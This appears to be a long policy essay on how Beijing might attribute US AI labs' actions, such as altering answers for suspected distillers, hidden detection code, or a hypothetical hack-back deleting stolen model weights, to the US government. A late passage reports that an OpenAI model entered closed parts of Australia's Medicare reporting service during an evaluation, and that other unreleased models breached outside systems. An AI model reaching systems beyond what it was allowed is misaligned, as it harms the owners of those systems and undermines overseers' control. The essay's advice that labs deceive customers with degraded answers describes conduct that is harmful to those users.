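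Much of the advisory's information could have come from the labs' own records of suspicious accounts, but some of it would have been hard to learn that way. The agencies described systems that Chinese companies use to check whether a lab has tampered with its answers, and wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development. American intelligence could have learned such things by spying on the companies. The labs' employees could also have pieced some of them together, for example from the text of the requests. The advisory gives the accused companies reason to wonder how much the NSA contributed, but they cannot tell.

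The agencies wrote cautiously that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this means awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* likewise describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice. American officials thus faced the same problem in reverse, since they had to decide whether private Chinese companies were acting for their state. They did not call the campaigns a state operation, although Chinese law obliges those companies to assist state intelligence.

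### Washington's advice to the labs

In the advisory, the agencies also urged American labs to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. A developer who trains a model on the altered answers benefits less from them and might not notice until the model performs badly.

When a lab alters its model's answers, it acts inside its own systems, so the tactic belongs to the mildest level of counter-intrusion. It still deceives the customer. The Next Web points out that labs would sometimes suspect ordinary customers by mistake, and those customers would get worse answers without any way of knowing. Chinese developers reportedly test for such tampering, so they are more likely than most customers to notice it.

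Before September, a developer in Hangzhou who noticed spoiled answers would have blamed the lab, but can now quote an NSA document that recommends spoiling them. A lab that was already doing so for commercial reasons would struggle to prove that it was not following government advice. Of the three cases, a lab's independent action became hardest to distinguish from a state's in this one, because the US government published its recommendations.

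### Beijing's reply to the advisory

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on September 9 by urging "the US side" to honor the understandings between the two presidents and stop making unfounded accusations, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She said China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and that the two countries should work together more closely. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded more harshly, calling the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the presidents were expected to discuss AI later that month.

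Mao named the United States, correctly, since three US agencies had signed the advisory. In the remarks these outlets quoted, she did not accuse the labs of supplying the evidence or mention the advice to spoil answers for suspected Chinese developers. She could have cited the advisory, in which the NSA told companies how to treat Chinese customers, to support her March claim that Washington asks technology companies to serve its political and military goals. The coming summit is the most likely reason she did not.

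The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* observes that Mao disputed neither the charges against particular companies nor the account of how they had disguised their requests. None of the six companies is known to have offered a rebuttal either, though the advisory had at least one weak point. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. An official who wanted to win the technical argument would have used this error, but Mao answered in general terms and did not discuss which charges were true.

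### What the three cases can show

The replies look more meaningful when compared with Beijing's response to the US government's own operation, the Justice Department's seizure of two hacking platforms' domains in August 2026. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that Lin Jian denied that charge and also called the United States "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire". The table compares that episode with the three cases.

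| Case | American action | Level | Official Chinese reply | US government named as author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Anthropic closed accounts, alerted authorities and blamed a Chinese state group | Own systems; public naming | Foreign ministry: groundless accusations and smears | No |
| Claude Code, March to July 2026 | Anthropic hid code that flagged users linked to China | Hidden detection code | Industry ministry: a "security backdoor"; uninstall or upgrade | No; it named Anthropic |
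| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | Labs complained; the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies and advised labs to alter answers | Public naming; advice on labs' own systems | Foreign ministry: "the US side" should stop its unfounded accusations | Yes, as author of the advisory |
| For comparison: domain seizures, August 2026 | The Justice Department seized two platforms' domains | State operation | Foreign ministry: the US is a "hacking and surveillance empire" | Yes |

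Chinese officials blamed the company and the US government each for its own actions. The Claude Code affair is the most informative case, because by July the press had reported both that the NSA was using Mythos and that Anthropic's engineers were working inside the agency. The ministry could have cited these ties to call the code an American operation, but it treated the code as one company's misconduct. This suggests that such ties don't automatically make a lab's act look like an American operation.

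The ministry may have had other reasons for leaving Washington out. Its vulnerability database exists to warn about software, and accusing foreign spies is the job of the MSS. A summit was also approaching, and both governments had reason to limit the dispute. The MSS's private conclusions are unknown, and it could have opened an investigation without announcing one.

None of the cases tested Beijing's ability to identify an unknown attacker. Anthropic signed its report on the hackers and admitted to the code within days of its discovery, and the agencies signed the advisory. After a secret hack-back, Chinese investigators would have to work out for themselves who did it.

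The damage was also slight. The hackers lost accounts they could replace, and Claude Code's users lost some privacy. A hack-back could destroy data or expose an intelligence operation, and the security services, rather than spokespeople and software regulators, would probably decide how to respond. The security services have said nothing publicly about any of the three.

Two of the cases also involve only Anthropic. By July, its fight with the Pentagon had given Chinese observers unusually good reasons to see it as separate from the US government. They might have reacted differently to hidden code in ChatGPT, since OpenAI has a former NSA director on its board and took the Pentagon contract that Anthropic refused.

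## When a rival would take a lab's action for a US operation

Suppose hackers steal the weights of an unreleased model from a US frontier lab, and the lab traces the files to a rented server in eastern China. Three weeks later, acting on its own and without telling anyone in Washington, the lab enters the server through a previously unknown software flaw and deletes the weights. Chinese investigators find only that files are missing and that there was a login they cannot explain.

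No lab is known to have done this. In this hypothetical case, nobody has admitted to the act, unlike in the three cases Beijing has answered so far, so investigators must work out who did it. The lab has an obvious motive, but so does any US agency that wants to keep advanced models out of Chinese hands. Investigators might also suspect a Chinese competitor or a criminal, but the reasoning is simpler with two suspects: the lab acting alone, and the US government acting through an agency or through the lab.

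### Prior odds and new evidence

Before the investigators examine the server, they have some idea of how likely it is that Washington is behind an intrusion of this kind. Statisticians call this the prior probability. A former NSA director on the lab's board, or lab engineers working inside the agency, would raise it. The investigators then consider how much more likely the evidence would be if Washington were responsible than if the lab had acted alone. That number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

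posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability that Washington took the action divided by the probability that the lab took it alone, so a 0.6 probability that Washington took it means odds of 1.5.

Evidence that fits both explanations equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The timing is one example, since a lab and an agency would both want to act soon after the theft. An official denial is another, because Washington would deny involvement either way. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that plausible deniability hardly existed even in its supposed heyday, so an experienced intelligence service would presumably give a denial little weight.

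Other evidence does help to distinguish an agency from a company. Suppose investigators think an agency is four times as likely as a company to get in through an unknown flaw, but only half as likely to delete the files and leave, because spies usually prefer to stay and watch. If the two judgments are independent, an intrusion with both features has a likelihood ratio of 4 × ½ = 2 in favor of an agency. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* gives an example of spies watching, from the documents Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA got into the computers from which Chinese hackers launched their intrusions, and used its access to learn about past victims, future targets and the hackers' tools.

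These numbers, like the others below, are illustrations, not estimates. If the ratio is 2, investigators who start with a prior of 0.3 end at 0.46, so they still think it slightly more likely that the lab acted alone. If the lab's ties have raised their prior to 0.6, they end at 0.75 on the same evidence.

A likelihood ratio of 2 may be too high today. A lab that has a model like Claude Mythos can find unknown flaws by itself, so skill no longer points clearly to a state. If investigators ignored the skill and counted only the quick deletion, the ratio would be one half, which would lower even a prior of 0.6 to 0.43.

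### The costs of each mistake

A probability does not settle what a government should do, because one mistake may be worse than the other. Let *a* be the cost to China of blaming Washington when the lab acted alone, and *b* the cost of excusing Washington when it was responsible. If *p* is the probability that Washington did it, blaming Washington has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and excusing it has an expected cost of p × b. Blaming is the cheaper choice when

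p > a / (a + b)

The threshold depends only on how the two costs compare. The table applies it to the two probabilities above.

| Costs | Threshold | Ties ignored (p = 0.46) | Ties counted (p = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly excusing is three times as costly (b = 3a) | 0.25 | Treats it as Washington's | Treats it as Washington's |
| Equal costs (a = b) | 0.50 | Treats it as the lab's | Treats it as Washington's |
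| Wrongly blaming is four times as costly (a = 4b) | 0.80 | Treats it as the lab's | Treats it as the lab's |

The ties change a rival's conclusion only in the middle row. With these probabilities, they matter when the rival considers wrongly blaming Washington between about 0.86 and 3 times as bad as wrongly excusing it. Below that range, the rival is worried enough about leaving an American attack unanswered to blame Washington even without the ties. Above it, the rival is worried enough about a needless quarrel to excuse Washington despite them.

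The result also depends heavily on the prior. With equal costs and a likelihood ratio of 2, any prior above one third is enough to blame Washington, and 0.3 is just below that. Investigators who ignored the lab's ties and started at 0.35 would end at 0.52 and still blame Washington. China's Ministry of State Security has accused the NSA of a long intrusion at the National Time Service Center, so its officers may well start above 0.35 for any skilled break-in at a sensitive site. If they do, the lab's ties increase their confidence but do not change their decision.

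Political scientists saw that these harms mattered long before anyone worried about hacking. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) suggested that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but might not gain by correcting the habit. After allowing for the probabilities, they may consider a needless spell of tension less harmful than trusting a state that turns out to be an enemy. In the model, such leaders believe that *b* is larger than *a*, and they accept some false alarms to avoid that mistake.

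The harm from a false alarm, *a*, also depends on how Beijing responds. A public accusation on the eve of a summit could damage talks that Beijing wants, so *a* would be large. A quiet retaliatory intrusion into an American network would do much less harm if it turned out to be a mistake, and an order to Chinese companies to strengthen their defenses would do almost none. The same government could therefore treat the deletion as Washington's when it plans its defenses but refuse to do so in public, without changing its mind about who did it.

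Some experimental evidence suggests that doubt about who is responsible makes retaliation milder without preventing it. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to various attacks. The cadets were more willing to escalate after attacks that the aggressor could deny, such as cyber operations and attacks by proxy groups, but they chose less intense responses than after open attacks. Sukin and Hedgecock's explanation is that deniable attacks are mild, so escalating from them carries little risk, whereas escalating from open fighting could be disastrous. Chinese officials may not reason as American cadets do, and the study did not cover a company recovering its own property. But a government that expects to respond mildly has less to lose from blaming the wrong party, so it needs less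 certainty before it acts.

### Governments look more united from outside

The ties matter more if foreign officials tend to see the US government and American companies as a single actor. Jervis's ninth hypothesis is that governments see the behavior of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". He traced this mostly to ignorance of the bargaining, confusion and disobedience behind another government's policies. Foreign observers see the finished policy and look for a rational plan behind it, although they know such a plan could not explain their own government's decisions. He noted the same habit in smaller settings. Company managers and union negotiators each tend to think the other side takes orders from its headquarters, and House Democrats and Republicans each see the other party as the more disciplined one.

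His example from Samoa resembles the hypothetical more closely. In the late 1880s the US and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands while their representatives there kept provoking one another. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy, so both became more suspicious. A lab that deleted files in China could have a similar effect, because officials in Beijing would see the deletion without knowing that the US government hadn't ordered it.

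The comparison has limits. The agents in Samoa were government representatives, so it was reasonable to suppose that they had orders, while a lab is a private company. Jervis also drew his hypotheses from history and psychology and did not test them systematically. Zhang's more recent account of Chinese analysts who look for coordinated American plots is consistent with Jervis's hypotheses, but it is anecdotal.

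Two more of his hypotheses help to explain when the ties would have most influence. The first is that decision-makers fit new information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous, as the login and missing files are in the hypothetical. The second is that they tend to overlook that facts consistent with their own view may fit another view just as well. An investigator who already suspects the NSA might count the timing of the deletion as further proof and give it a ratio greater than 1. The ratio should be 1, because a lab acting on its own would have deleted the files at the same time.

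Jervis also observed that people harmed by others usually attribute the harm to hostile motives and overlook their own part in provoking it. Chinese officials who knew of the theft might still see the deletion as part of an American campaign against China's technology. If a separate Chinese agency or a private company committed the theft, some officials might not know about it.

### Why a defensive break-in looks like an attack

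Buchanan's argument is about the intrusion itself, whoever the intruder is. A military that wants to be able to disrupt a foreign network has to break in well in advance, study the system and build tools for it. A government may also break in defensively, to find out what hackers are planning. The victim cannot easily tell the two purposes apart. Buchanan concludes that every intrusion into an important network is threatening, because even one that began as defense can quickly be put to another use. The attackers who wiped computers at Sony and at the oil company Aramco, for instance, needed no more access than a defensive intruder does.

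A lab that enters a server to delete its own model weights also gains the access needed to delete everything else on it. Investigators could establish that the weights were missing, but they would have trouble proving that the intruder had copied nothing, left no hidden program behind and touched no connected machine. If the server belonged to a contractor of the Ministry of State Security, the ministry would have to plan as if the intruder had done all three.

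According to Buchanan, officials judge an intrusion by how much they trust the intruder's country, how critical the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. None of these depends on a lab's ties. Fear based on these factors raises *b*, the harm from wrongly excusing Washington, and so lowers the threshold for blaming it. Buchanan's argument therefore supports the conclusion that a rival might blame Washington, but it makes the ties less important, because a frightened government might blame Washington for the deletion even if the lab had no ties to US intelligence.

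American officials have made a similar mistake themselves. In *Roundtable 10-6* by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), Buchanan, replying to reviewers of his book, recalled the 1998 intrusion into US military networks known as Solar Sunrise. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun. The hackers had no ties to Iraq that could have misled the officials. An intrusion into an important network at a tense time was enough to cause the mistake.

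Nobody retaliated against Iraq over Solar Sunrise, and Buchanan acknowledged in 2018 that no country had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike. He worried more about a misreading during a crisis, when officials might show less restraint. The model supports his concern. In a confrontation over Taiwan, an unanswered American attack on Chinese networks could be disastrous, so *b* would rise sharply, and Beijing might act on a probability it would have ignored a month earlier.

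### A crime that nobody punishes

US law also gives a rival reason to suspect government involvement. It is a crime in the United States for a private company to hack back at its attackers, so a Chinese lawyer could reasonably doubt that a large American company would risk it without the government's permission. If prosecutors then charged nobody, permission would seem the likely explanation.

Suppose the investigators in the model are certain that prosecutors would bring no charges after a US government operation, and think there is an even chance that they would bring charges within a year if the lab had acted alone. A year without charges would then be twice as likely if the operation was Washington's. It would raise the probability of a US operation from 0.46 to 0.63 for investigators who ignored the ties, and from 0.75 to 0.86 for those who counted them. If wrongly blaming Washington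 and wrongly clearing it are equally bad, both groups would now blame Washington.

But an even chance of charges is probably far too high. American prosecutors might never learn of the break-in, because the victim would have to explain how it got the weights if it reported the crime. They would also need evidence from a server in China, which the Chinese authorities would be very unlikely to hand over. Prosecutors might also sympathize with a company that had only destroyed property stolen from it. If the investigators put the chance of charges at one in ten, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, and they would learn almost nothing from the lack of a prosecution.

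Since August 2026, the White House's program for vetted companies has given Chinese investigators another reason for suspicion. The program covers only foreign criminal groups, so the deletion would fall outside it if the thieves worked for the Chinese state. But they might think that Washington had classed the thieves as criminals and secretly approved the operation.

### Instructions, direction or control

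International law has a stricter standard for attributing the deletion to a state. The main reference is the articles on state responsibility written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, discusses four ways a hacker's conduct can be attributed to a state. Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as Cyber Command. Article 5 covers people or companies whom national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

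Article 8 is the most relevant to a lab. Any one of instructions, direction or control is enough, but it must relate to the particular act. The International Court of Justice explained in 1986 how much control it required, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, rebels who depended heavily on American money and support. The court held the United States responsible for its own part in the war, but not for everything the contras did. For that, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in question.

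In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to organized armed groups. A state meets it by helping to plan and supervise a group's military operations, as well as paying and equipping the group. Chatham House treats this test as generally sufficient in armed conflict, but the test is a poor fit for a lab that deletes files in peacetime.

None of the labs' known ties would make the deletion an American act under article 8. A former general on the board, engineers at the NSA and a contract to supply it with a model are general relationships, which are insufficient under the Nicaragua ruling. According to Chatham House, even suggesting a target or paying for the work is not enough by itself. The United States would therefore not be responsible if an FBI agent told the lab where its files were, but it would be if an NSA official told the lab to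 delete them.

The result could be different for a lab that joined the new White House program, because participants act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. An operation that officials had approved would almost certainly count as an act of the United States. If the program also gave the lab governmental authority under article 5, the United States could be responsible even when the lab exceeded its permission, as long as the lab was still acting in its official capacity. A state is usually not responsible when a private helper goes beyond lawful instructions, unless the helper is under the state's effective control.

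Officials' response afterward could also matter. If the president only congratulated the lab, that would be endorsement, which does not satisfy article 11. But if he announced that the United States had taken its property back, he might make the operation an act of the United States after the fact.

Responsibility also requires that the act break an international obligation. States disagree about whether a small intrusion into a private server violates the sovereignty of the country where the server is located. Chatham House found that no state had explicitly tied its public accusations about hacking to a breach of international law. Governments make legal assessments in private, because they need one before taking countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offending state stop. China has been cautious about countermeasures in cyberspace, but it does not need a legal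 finding to expel diplomats or restrict American companies' business in China.

### Delegating to hackers and tolerating them

Legal responsibility is a poor guide to how officials think about private hackers, since states use such hackers in many ways that fall short of control. Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, describes governments as delegating work to hackers outside their intelligence services, orchestrating them or passively supporting them. Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, a review of Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, explains the categories in more detail:

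- **Delegation** means that a government hires the hackers and supervises them closely. The United States is Maurer's main example.
- **Orchestration** means that it gives money, training or other support to a group that already shares its goals, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards have done.
- **Sanctioning** means that it knows what the hackers are doing and lets them continue. The word has its sense of "permitting" here, not "punishing". Maurer's main example is Russia, which did not stop a pro-Kremlin youth movement from flooding Estonian websites with traffic in 2007.

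Maurer thinks the legal tests are too demanding to help politicians with most of the cases they face, so he defines a proxy much more broadly. His definition includes anyone who carries out or directly contributes to an offensive operation that a state knowingly enables, even passively.

A lab's work for the NSA is delegation. The deletion would be sanctioning at most, and only if American officials knew about it and tolerated it. Chinese investigators might not distinguish between the two, because the same company would be involved in both.

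Maurer found that the United States controls its contractors closely. Cyber Command requires them to be US-owned or to get special approval, and to use American citizens with top secret clearances. It does not let them work remotely, and some share a building with their government counterparts. The government can punish misconduct with civil penalties or arrest. An investigator who had read this would not expect an American company with NSA contracts to hack abroad on its own, and might conclude that one caught doing so had permission. Such close control makes an unauthorized hack less likely, but if one happened, a rival would find it harder to believe that the government had not approved it.

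A rival that adopted the wider standard would only have to decide whether Washington knew about the deletion and did nothing, rather than whether Washington had ordered it, as in the model. Once China had complained privately and the US government had failed to act, the wider standard would be met, whatever the lab's ties.

The principle of due diligence in international law offers a partial basis for holding a state responsible for a private lab's actions. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this binds them in cyberspace. According to Chatham House, most of the states that have published a position think it does, and France and Switzerland would allow countermeasures against a state that fails to comply.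 The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand deny that it is customary law. Washington has therefore rejected the rule under which China could most easily hold it responsible for a lab that acted alone. Mannan points out that a victim who relies on due diligence also gives up the larger claim that the attack was the state's own, because the state then answers only for failing to prevent it.

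### Public quarrels and what a rival can learn in secret

A rival may know enough about American politics to doubt that the lab was following orders. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its place as a defense supplier and sued. Most Chinese commentators thought the dispute was real. If the deleted weights were Anthropic's, investigators might think that Washington did not much want to help the company, or that Anthropic had given up on getting help and acted alone.

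However, the quarrel would change the rival's conclusion only if it lowered the prior from 0.6 to below one third, cancelling nearly all of the increase from the lab's ties. This assumes a likelihood ratio of 2 and that wrongly blaming the US is as bad as wrongly clearing it. The quarrel was over the Pentagon's terms, and the NSA kept using Mythos during it. It also would not help OpenAI, Google or xAI, which have had no comparable public break with the government.

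People seem to distinguish a sponsor from its proxy even when they know the two are connected. Sukin and Hedgecock cite survey experiments by Williamson in which people wanted to retaliate as forcefully against a proxy group as against a state, but blamed the sponsoring state less when a proxy had carried out the attack. If Chinese officials reacted the same way, they might want to punish the lab severely without holding Washington fully responsible.

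Chinese officials also have experience with state hackers who sometimes act on their own. In his introduction to Nye and colleagues' roundtable, Nye notes that some Chinese hackers worked for the People's Liberation Army by day and for themselves in the evening. Kollars, one of the reviewers, argues that a victim government unsure how closely a hacker is tied to the state may hesitate to escalate, because the state might only have benefited from someone else's attack. Officials who have had to explain such hackers to foreigners should find it easier than most to imagine an American engineer acting without orders. But Jervis would expect them not to make that connection, because people who know how disorderly their own government is still tend to see other governments as orderly.

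The strongest reason to doubt the inference may be that China would not have to guess. Its intelligence services are trying to learn what happens inside the labs, and might have a source there or intercept messages about the deletion. With strong evidence, the ties would hardly affect the investigators' conclusion. If they found something twenty times as likely under a US government operation as under a lab acting alone, they would put the probability of a government operation at 0.90 without the ties and 0.97 with them. If the evidence favored a lab acting alone just as strongly, the probabilities would be 0.02 and 0.07.

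Outsiders usually have much less evidence. Canfil (2016) observes in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that few public signs connect a state to an attack, especially when the state works through intermediaries. A good source inside a lab could also miss the most important fact, because cleared employees may not tell uncleared colleagues about classified work. A spy's report that nobody at the company had mentioned the NSA would be weak evidence that the lab wasn't working with it.

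### Reasons to keep quiet

Even if the investigators were sure Washington was responsible, their government might not treat the deletion as an American attack. A complaint would draw attention to the stolen American weights that had been on a Chinese server, and it could reveal how China had detected the intrusion. A government that accused Washington in public would also face pressure at home to respond.

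In a study of the Gulf cited by Sukin and Hedgecock, Abramson and Baram found that states chose to save face and calm matters down after cyberattacks even when they were highly confident who was responsible. A private Chinese company might not even tell its own government that the weights had been deleted. If it had bought them from thieves, it might prefer to lose them quietly, and no official would have to decide whether the lab or Washington had deleted them.

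If Beijing stayed silent, Americans would learn little about what it believed. It might have concluded that the lab acted alone, or it might have blamed the NSA and decided to retaliate in secret rather than in public. The lab could easily misread the silence as success and repeat the operation. Each repetition would give Chinese investigators another unexplained break-in and make them more likely to attribute the next one to the US government.

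### Blaming Washington whatever the ties

Conversely, Beijing might blame Washington even if the lab had no ties to US agencies. This could happen if Beijing already thought US involvement likely enough to assign blame, or if it needed little confidence to do so. It could also happen under the wider standard of responsibility, which holds the US government answerable for what its AI companies do. Beijing has shown some sign of adopting that standard. In August 2026 a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television demanded that Washington prove its AI companies were subject to common rules.

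A rival could also benefit from publicly accusing the US government, whether or not its officials believed the accusation. China has long presented itself as the main victim of American hacking, and an attack by the US government would fit that account better than one by an angry company. The lab's ties would make the accusation more believable abroad, even if they hadn't persuaded Chinese officials. A foreign ministry spokesperson could cite the lab's contracts and press reports about engineers inside the NSA, which might convince governments in Asia or Africa that knew nothing else about the incident.

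## Ways to keep a lab's response distinct from a state's

If a lab destroys stolen files on a foreign server without first asking the US government, its staff commit a crime under US law. American officials may first hear of the operation from an angry foreign government, and they would have trouble explaining something they knew nothing about. The lab could also destroy any access the NSA had to the server, since the agency has watched foreign hackers from inside the hackers' own computers.

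If a lab asks for approval to hack its intruders and gets it, the hack won't surprise officials in Washington, but the lab is no longer acting for itself. Beijing would be right to call a hack approved under the White House's new program an American operation. The program covers only criminal groups, so a lab could not get approval to hack intruders who clearly work for the Ministry of State Security (MSS).

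Telling officials about a planned break-in without asking for permission could easily turn out worse for a lab than either asking or not telling them at all. Officials who know about the plan and do nothing have tolerated it, which is enough to make the lab a proxy in Maurer's broad sense of the word. Washington would then share the blame without having supervised the operation.

Several measures could make it easier to tell a lab's conduct from a government's, or spare the lab from having to choose. Their value abroad depends largely on whether rival states can check them.

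### A promise to stay out of other people's systems

A lab could publicly promise that neither its staff nor its models will enter a computer without the owner's consent, even if provoked. US law already forbids nearly everything this would rule out, so the lab would give up little and a rival would learn little from the promise. A promise not to join the White House program would mean more, since the lab would be giving up something lawful, but outsiders could check it only if the government published the participants' names.

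OpenAI and Anthropic made no such promise when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers who signed committed to building mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms would help if a model escaped control by accident, but a company that meant to break into a server would have no reason to use them.

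The most immediate difficulty with a lab promising never to enter anyone's computer is that its models may do so by accident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that OpenAI and more than 130 other companies have called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats, partly because unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models had unexpectedly breached outside systems. These incidents would already have broken such a promise. A lab could instead promise not to enter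 computers deliberately, but a foreign investigator would then have to judge its intentions, which are hard to determine from server logs.

A believable promise could also protect the lab's reputation while making the US government look guiltier, because if investigators rule out the lab, the remaining suspect is a US agency. In the earlier model, a promise that halved the odds of the lab having acted alone would raise the probability of a US operation from 0.46 to 0.63, assuming investigators expected an agency to do its own hacking.

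### Handing the evidence to the government

A lab can also give its evidence to the FBI or to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and leave any action to them. CISA can warn other potential victims, and the FBI can use the evidence to ask a judge for permission to disrupt the intruders' equipment.

The Justice Department (2026) announced an operation of this kind on August 26. The FBI seized domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, under an order from a federal court in Southern California. According to the department, a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had built and run both, and its members worked for a company in Nanjing. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice Department.

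According to InternetUA, the group controlled thousands of hijacked devices, and the programmers had written the domain names directly into the devices' software. Once the FBI held the domains, the devices could no longer reach their operators, and the department declared the network inoperable. CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation*, which appears to describe the same action, leaves open how well the operators might recover.

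Lumen, a private American network operator, had helped. It wrote on its blog that it had watched the group profile and attack government, defense and aerospace organizations over the past year, and that it had shared threat data with the FBI. A lab in the same position could do the same without touching a foreign computer.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied by accusing Washington of attacking Chinese infrastructure to prepare for "large-scale sabotage in the future". His remarks, as the Global Times reported them, do not mention Lumen. This one case suggests that when a company supplies evidence for a public, court-authorized operation, the government can take most of the blame. A lab might not escape notice as easily, since Chinese state media already criticize Anthropic by name.

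The company's help then becomes part of a state operation, and American officials described this one in combative terms. John Eisenberg, the Justice Department's national security chief, spoke of "going on the offensive" against cyber threats, and the US attorney in charge of "taking the fight" to hackers sponsored by China. A lab that passed its logs to these officials could hardly object if a Chinese newspaper called it a contributor to an American cyber offensive.

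The case also shows how readily Washington treats a private company's work as a state's. The department said QTFY's customers included hackers who worked for the MSS, and it described the group as state-sponsored. The court papers may contain better evidence of sponsorship, but a Chinese lawyer could point out that several American labs also sell to their government's security agencies and ask why the same label should not apply to them.

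A domain seizure has serious limits as a way to recover stolen weights. An American court order has no force over a server in eastern China, so the FBI could cut off the thieves' access to their tools but not delete what they had taken. Seizures are also slow. QTFY's hacking went back to 2018, and Lumen had followed it for a year before the seizure, but a thief can copy weights to a second server in hours.

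A suspicious rival could verify a domain seizure better than most measures, because the seized domains stop working, the court papers are public, and a named government department takes responsibility. But the rival could not tell how much of the evidence came from a company and how much from American spying. A lab that chose to deal with CISA because it seemed less threatening than other agencies would gain little, since CISA signed September's advisory on distillation with the NSA and the FBI.

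### Separating the security team from intelligence work

Banks keep the analysts who rate a company's shares apart from the bankers who advise the company. A lab could similarly separate the people who investigate intruders from those who support intelligence customers, such as the engineers Anthropic has reportedly placed at the NSA. The two groups would have different managers, offices and computer systems. The investigators would not hold clearances for offensive work, and anyone moving between the groups would first have a long waiting period. The lab would record every request for information that one group made to the other.

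The separation would help a lab back up a denial. If hackers broke into a Chinese server after a theft from the lab, the lab's security chief could say what the security team had done, without secrecy rules preventing a full answer. The separation would also make it harder for an agency to exploit an intrusion, for instance by asking an engineer it already knew to pass on the intruder's address.

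Keeping the two groups separate would be hard. The engineers who best understand how a model finds and exploits flaws are probably useful to both, and there may not be many of them. Both groups also answer to the same chief executive and board, and at OpenAI a former head of the NSA sits on the committee that oversees security. The example of the NSA and Cyber Command is discouraging, because their legal separation does little to reassure foreign governments while one general leads both.

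The wall would also conflict with giving evidence to the government. A lab's security team has to share information with American agencies to get the FBI's help, but it can't be sure that the NSA won't read the logs it gives the FBI. The lab could limit this risk by sending everything through one office and keeping a record of what it sent, but the record wouldn't show who read the material afterward.

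Rivals could verify very little of this. Auditing the intelligence side would require a US security clearance, and a Chinese official would not trust an auditor the US government had vetted. A foreign auditor could still inspect the security team, which would hold no classified material. The auditor could compare the team's staff list with the list of cleared employees, if the lab were allowed to disclose those names, and examine the team's outgoing connections for signs of hacking. The audit could show that the security team had stayed within its own network, but it would not cover anyone else at the company.

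### Telling users about detection code

The Chinese industry ministry would have had less to complain about in the Claude Code affair if Anthropic had told users that the program checked for unauthorized access. With each release, a lab could publish a short notice listing the kinds of information its software collects to detect abuse, where it sends them and how long the company keeps them. The lab could still keep the exact tests secret. A notice that the program "checks system settings and network addresses for signs of resale" would inform honest users without revealing to resellers which clock setting exposed them.

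Resellers would still benefit somewhat from knowing to look. But they have the program on their own machines, and developers took only about three months to find the hidden code in Claude Code without any hint. Hidden code therefore gives a lab only a temporary advantage, and causes a scandal when someone finds it.

This is the easiest of the measures for a rival to check. A Chinese engineer can take the program apart and compare it with the notice, and any undisclosed function would be evidence of bad faith. But nobody outside the lab could check what happens on its servers, including whether it had deleted the information on schedule or given it to an agency. American surveillance orders often come with a duty of secrecy, so the lab might not be free to correct its own notice. A notice would also not help explain an unclaimed break-in, since a lab can disclose only the software it admits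 is its own.

### Warning Beijing through official channels

In principle, Washington could tell Beijing about a lab's action before Chinese investigators drew their own conclusions. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel that might be used for this.

Economic officials prepared the US-China agreement to open an AI incident reporting channel. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they met in New York to discuss early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI talks within the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

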